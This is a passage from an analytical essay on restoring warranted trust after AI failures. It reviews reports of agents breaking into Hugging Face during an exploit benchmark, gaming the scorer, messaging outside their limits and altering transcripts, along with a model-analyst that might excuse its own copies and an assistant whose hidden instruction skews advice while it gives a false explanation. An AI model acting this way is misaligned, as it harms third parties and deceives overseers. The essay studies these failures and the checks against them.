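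GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the team was relying on it to report misconduct by other copies of itself. The team didn't catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. This doubt applies especially to the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive humans, since an analyst that overlooked or excused deception would have produced the same result.

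Investigators could reduce these problems by having another developer's model repeat the analysis, since it might make different mistakes. They could also hide known examples of deception among the transcripts and count how many the analysts report. The team got somewhat better results by changing the analysts' instructions, but thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. No group of people could have read all this material in six days, however, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

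### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside team published. The team's work had informed part of OpenAI's report, but the team did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

The two accounts agree on most of the events but explain them differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, calls agents looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also acknowledges that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The difference in emphasis matters for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could make the test safer by keeping the answers off the internet, but agents that wanted to fool the scorer might have attacked any site they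 thought held clues about it.

OpenAI could also provide figures that the outside team did not have. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This fits the outside team's view that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat.

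For other claims, readers have little or nothing besides OpenAI's word.

| OpenAI's claim | What the outside team adds |
|---|---|
| The transcripts it supplied were unredacted | It noticed no sign of redaction |
| Cheating and the more serious unauthorised communication increased during training | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| The safeguards in its public products would have made such attacks far less likely | It thinks one of them would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not test this |
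| Its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Nothing, because safeguards were out of scope |

The claim about training matters because it concerns the cause of the failure. OpenAI used AI monitors to search the chains of thought from past training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking out of their assigned limits, which would have taught the model to do so again. This explanation is plausible, and the technical report includes charts of the increase. But outsiders would need the training records and the chance to run the kind of retraining experiment METR proposed in October to confirm it.

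The claims about safeguards need more caution. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from one of its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. The claim that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning is harder to assess. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past training. If the new system benefited in the same way, it has an advantage on this incident that it would not have on a new one. The technical report also omits how many false alarms the system raises, and staff who receive too many may stop responding to them.

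OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the outside team's finding of altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both accounts can be right if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report settles whether they do. The question matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on such monitors.

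In its account, OpenAI also admits to failures that the outside team had no mandate to investigate. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. By 5 July, the company knew that agents had taken control of an internal system, but resumed the tests two days later after making some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so these admissions are more credible than its claims about safeguards. But without an outside investigation of how staff responded, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has disclosed every warning it had.

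## Can inspection restore trust after it breaks?

After a failure, people may start trusting a system again even though nobody has fixed it. Suppose the savings customer learns that account A would have earned her $55 more than account B, which the assistant recommended. The company apologises, and she goes back to using the assistant. Her renewed trust is warranted only if she would have stayed away had the company left the hidden instruction in place.

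An honest inspection can also rightly lower trust. Some people may have believed in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by mistake. Outside investigators reported that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, which gave those people good reason to trust the agents less. Such a report may disappoint a company that invites inspectors to win back customers, but the customers are better off with it.

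Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after a failure. Researchers have mostly measured whether people's trust returns, and have seldom checked whether it is warranted.

### Why mistakes and dishonesty need different repairs

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Depending on the version, she had done this either on purpose or because she did not know the tax rules well enough. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

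An apology generally worked better than a denial when the job applicant was accused of ignorance. But when she was accused of deliberate falsification, students who heard her deny it rated her integrity higher, were more willing to hire her, and would have given her more responsibility than students who heard her apologize. The recruiter had only hearsay, so the students could not tell whether the denial was true.

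Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. Skilled accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake doesn't prove that an accountant is unskilled. But people expect an honest accountant never to falsify a return, so they judge her dishonest if she does it even once. Later honest returns prove little, because a dishonest accountant also files honest returns when she expects somebody to check.

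This is often a reasonable way to think. Suppose that 90% of accountants are skilled and 90% are honest. In any year, a skilled accountant has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake and an unskilled one has a 25% chance. An honest accountant has a 0.1% chance of filing a return that looks deliberately false, and a dishonest one has a 5% chance. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Chance that she is skilled, if she made a serious mistake | Chance that she is honest, if she seems to have falsified a return |
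|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 90% |
| Just after | 64% | 15% |
| After one clean year | 70% | 16% |
| Clean years needed to get back to 90% | 7 | 78 |

A few years of good behaviour can restore trust in her competence, but restoring trust in her honesty that way would take longer than her career. Inspection is therefore most useful after a failure of honesty. Someone who reads her emails and working papers can learn why she filed the return, without waiting decades to see whether she does it again.

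In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues added evidence of the accused person's guilt or innocence. Trust recovered better when she had apologised and the evidence showed guilt, or when she had denied the accusation and the evidence showed innocence. A false denial is therefore risky for anyone who expects an inspection. Saying nothing is risky too. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of accusation, since it neither disputes the guilt nor offers any improvement.

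### How organisations regain trust

When a company fails, the person who made the visible mistake is rarely the only cause. The first explanation for the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery was mistakes by individual employees, but the official investigation found management lapses, inadequate maintenance, poor training and unclear responsibilities. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) uses this case to argue that a company has to examine all its parts before it can credibly claim to have fixed the problem.

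Gillespie and Dietz propose four stages for repairing trust in a company. The company first acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops anything that is still dangerous. It then diagnoses the causes, makes reforms to address them, and evaluates whether the reforms worked. Some reforms constrain bad behaviour, for example through monitoring and penalties, while others demonstrate good intentions, for example through compensation. Gillespie and Dietz expect constraints to matter more than demonstrations of good intentions after dishonesty, because people discount displays of good character from someone they already think is dishonest.

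They also expect a frank diagnosis to lower trust further at first, especially if it reveals bad faith, but they think hiding the findings would do more damage. They argue that constraints are more convincing when a company accepts them voluntarily, because people may suspect that a company forced into them will look for ways around them. They cite a 2005 study by Nakayachi and Watabe in which companies that voluntarily introduced monitoring and penalties regained some consumer trust. This is fairly close to evidence that inspection restores trust, but it concerns a company's willingness to be monitored, not how people respond to what the monitors find.

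According to Gillespie and Dietz, a company can appear trustworthy again without the fourth stage, evaluation. They may be right, but warranted trust depends on evaluation, because nobody knows whether the reforms worked until somebody checks.

Their theory is about employees, and they did not test it. Employees can often tell when their company has published a false diagnosis, but customers usually can't, so a dishonest company might fool them for much longer. *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* uses the theory to study a British utility company after a fraud and data manipulation scandal. But a single case can't separate the effect of an open investigation from the effects of the apologies and reforms that accompanied it.

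### Experiments with robots and AI advice

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested four things a robot can say to repair trust in a study of 240 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). Each person worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that had to pick out boxes with the right serial numbers. After picking a wrong box, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Esterwood reports in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) that after three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three performed about equally.

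Robert compared the result to the rule "three strikes and you're out". But the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show that the third mistake was a turning point. In another of their experiments, which measured trust after each mistake, the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake. The participants' scepticism seems sensible, because a robot that promises to improve and then picks another wrong box hasn't earned their trust back.

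*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) gives the clearest example of trust recovering without good reason. In the study, 300 people judged a simulated AI's identifications of 30 shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as circles or cats, and half were obscure animals or made-up shapes, so people couldn't tell whether the AI was right about these. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, one group got an apology from the AI, another a denial of fault, a third a promise to improve, and a fourth a message saying the AI's model had been updated. A fifth group got no message.

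Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task after the AI's bad stretch. By the end, people who had read that the AI had been updated trusted it about 0.7 points more than those who had read nothing, and more than participants had on average before the mistakes. The researchers had not updated anything, and had added a six-second wait to make the claim more believable. Since the AI was equally accurate for every group, the extra 0.7 points came from the message alone. But the AI did improve for everyone after that point, and people might have reacted quite differently to the message if the AI had stayed wrong 80% of the time.

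Participants also judged the AI on unfamiliar items by how it did on familiar ones. If it had just identified a familiar item correctly, the odds that they accepted its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times higher. This rule works well if the AI is about equally reliable on both. But a developer who fixed only the mistakes customers can see might also win back their trust on questions where they can't spot mistakes.

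In most such experiments, the researchers write the machine's explanation. The robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) blames one wrong delivery on a smudge on its cameras and says a staff member has cleaned the lens. Such experiments can show how people respond to an explanation, but not whether a real robot would give a true one.

The evidence on what a machine should say to repair trust is also mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot that apologised and accepted the blame did better than one that denied it. The same paper also reports that a robot lost more trust by breaking a promise than by failing again after a simpler repair.

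Research on apologies from language models is still limited. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared formulaic, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Users broadly preferred explanatory apologies, though they disagreed about what was appropriate when a chatbot had made something up. The study had no group without an apology, so it can't show how much trust any of the apologies restored.

An apology might still be useful if it predicted better behaviour. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined this in a repeated game in which pairs of language-model agents could apologise, pay compensation, and then cooperate or defect. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often accompanied cooperation in some situations. Across all the models, however, neither cooperative language nor compensation was a reliable sign of cooperation, and some pairs kept defecting after an apology. The paper recommends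 judging repair by what an agent does next.

None of these experiments tested an independent inspection. To test one, researchers could tell all participants about the same failure, then randomly give each a favourable inspection report, an unfavourable one or none. Suppose trust averaged 3.0 with no report, 3.8 with the favourable one and 3.7 with the unfavourable one. Trust would have risen mostly because people knew somebody had inspected the system, whatever the report concluded.

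### When a user asks the assistant what went wrong

The savings customer can ask the assistant why it recommended the worse account. It might apologise, explain that it concentrated on B's opening rate and overlooked the drop after six months, and promise to compare whole years in future. This reply combines three of the repairs that Esterwood and Robert tested, and it could well restore her trust.

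But the explanation is a new output, and may be no more faithful than Claude's was when it described the schoolbook method for an addition it had done another way. The promise gives her even less reason for trust, because her complaint doesn't change the model's weights. Unless the product carries information from one chat to another, the next customer will get the same model with the same hidden line.

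The false explanation also helps the company because it makes a failure of integrity look like a failure of competence, which people forgive more readily after an apology. If the assistant admitted that its instructions favoured B, the customer would probably trust it less, with good reason.

To check the explanation, an investigator would start with the logs. They should include the system prompt, the version of the model, the full chain of thought and any web pages the assistant opened. The logs would reveal the hidden line but not whether it mattered, so she would also run the conversation again with each suspected cause removed. To remove the supposed oversight, she could state in the question that A earns $55 more over the year. The results might look like this:

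| Recommendations of account B in 100 runs | Hidden line present | Hidden line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 90 | 20 |
| Question states that A earns $55 more | 86 | 4 |

The assistant did overlook the drop in B's rate, but that was not the main reason it recommended B. When the difference in earnings is stated, it still recommends B in 86 of 100 runs. Removing the hidden line has a much larger effect, leaving 20 bad recommendations, most of which the oversight seems to explain.

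Such reruns require the version of the model that failed. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could rerun its agents this way. A company can shut down a dangerous model and still preserve a copy that investigators can run in isolation.

After the company fixes the assistant, testers need to make sure that a clean result isn't just luck. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Testers can save a lot of effort by finding conditions in which the old version often fails and testing the new version in them. They should also test new cases, because the company may have corrected only the ones it knew about.

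### OpenAI's response to the summer's incidents

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives wanted more details, including how the agents had rationalised their actions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating.

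The research on silence suggests that this would cost OpenAI some trust. But Gillespie and Dietz advise companies to diagnose a failure before explaining it, and one early press suggestion about the agents' motives did turn out to be wrong. Gillespie and Dietz mention interim reports of verified findings as a compromise. OpenAI added an update on 29 July saying that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the agents' behaviour, and published its full technical report 36 days after the first announcement.

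Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the attack to be released for others to study and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The details would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's agents were likely to attack again. The computing power would not, though it would compensate for some of the harm and might make other companies safer.

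By 26 August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It said this had caused significant cost and delay. Gillespie and Dietz cite research in which offers of penance restored cooperation better than words alone, so the pause may have been more persuasive than an apology. But how much safer the agents became depends on what OpenAI changed during the pause.

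OpenAI said it was isolating its test machines better and restricting their internet access. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests that led to the break-in had no such monitoring. New training rewards agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

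ITPro reports that OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. This is a good sign about the company, since it acted on a bad test result even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. But the result suggests that the reforms had not yet removed one of the model faults behind the Hugging Face incident.

Most of the failures OpenAI describes are failures of competence, such as weak isolation, missing monitors and warnings that did not reach the right people. California's lawsuit makes a more serious allegation. In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the number 80 means little unless we know what counts as an incident and roughly how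 many tasks the agents performed. But if Bonta is right about the culture, better isolation isn't enough, because the company could weaken it again when it became inconvenient.

The lawsuit could produce better evidence about the company's conduct than the inspections have so far. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, whereas the outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A settlement could keep much of this evidence from the public. The admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure also included the hacking of an Australian government website. An Australian inquiry could add independent evidence about that incident if it can compel companies to hand over their records.

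The effect of any of this on public trust is much harder to determine. In November, Mother Jones described approval of OpenAI's technology as "plummeting", but it gave no poll figures. Pollsters could measure a change only if they had asked similar groups of people the same question before July and again afterwards. Even a clear recovery after 26 August would not show that the outside investigation caused it, because OpenAI published its own report on the same day. News about other companies' agents could have changed people's answers too.

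### The steps of a repair

Trust can recover with good reason only if someone finds and fixes the cause of the failure and an outsider tests the fix. The results then have to reach the people deciding whether to trust the system, and the checks have to continue.

| Step | The savings assistant | OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Run the conversation again with and without the hidden line | Outsiders read the agents' reasoning, but only OpenAI has examined how training contributed |
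| Fix it | Remove the line and correct the comparison of rates | Better isolation, more monitoring and new training |
| Have an outsider test the fix | Try new banks and products, using the live system prompt | Assessments agreed in November cover parts of this |
| Publish | Report how often the assistant chose the worse account before and after | Two reports on 26 August, with the assessors' reports to follow |
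| Keep checking | Repeat the test whenever the model or system prompt changes | OpenAI plans further assessments, but they are voluntary |

Some of OpenAI's reforms are specific enough to test. An outsider could stage 20 severe alerts at random times, without warning the staff, and count how often the staff pause the activity when they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If they paused it all 20 times, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would still be about 14%, so the outsider would have to repeat the exercise. To test the new training, the outsider could give agents impossible tasks they had never seen, leave an unauthorised shortcut available, and count how many stop rather than take it.

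The outsider and the company should agree before testing that the results will be published whatever they are. If OpenAI replaces the tested model a month later, the training that taught it to stop may work less well on the new one, so somebody has to run the impossible tasks again.
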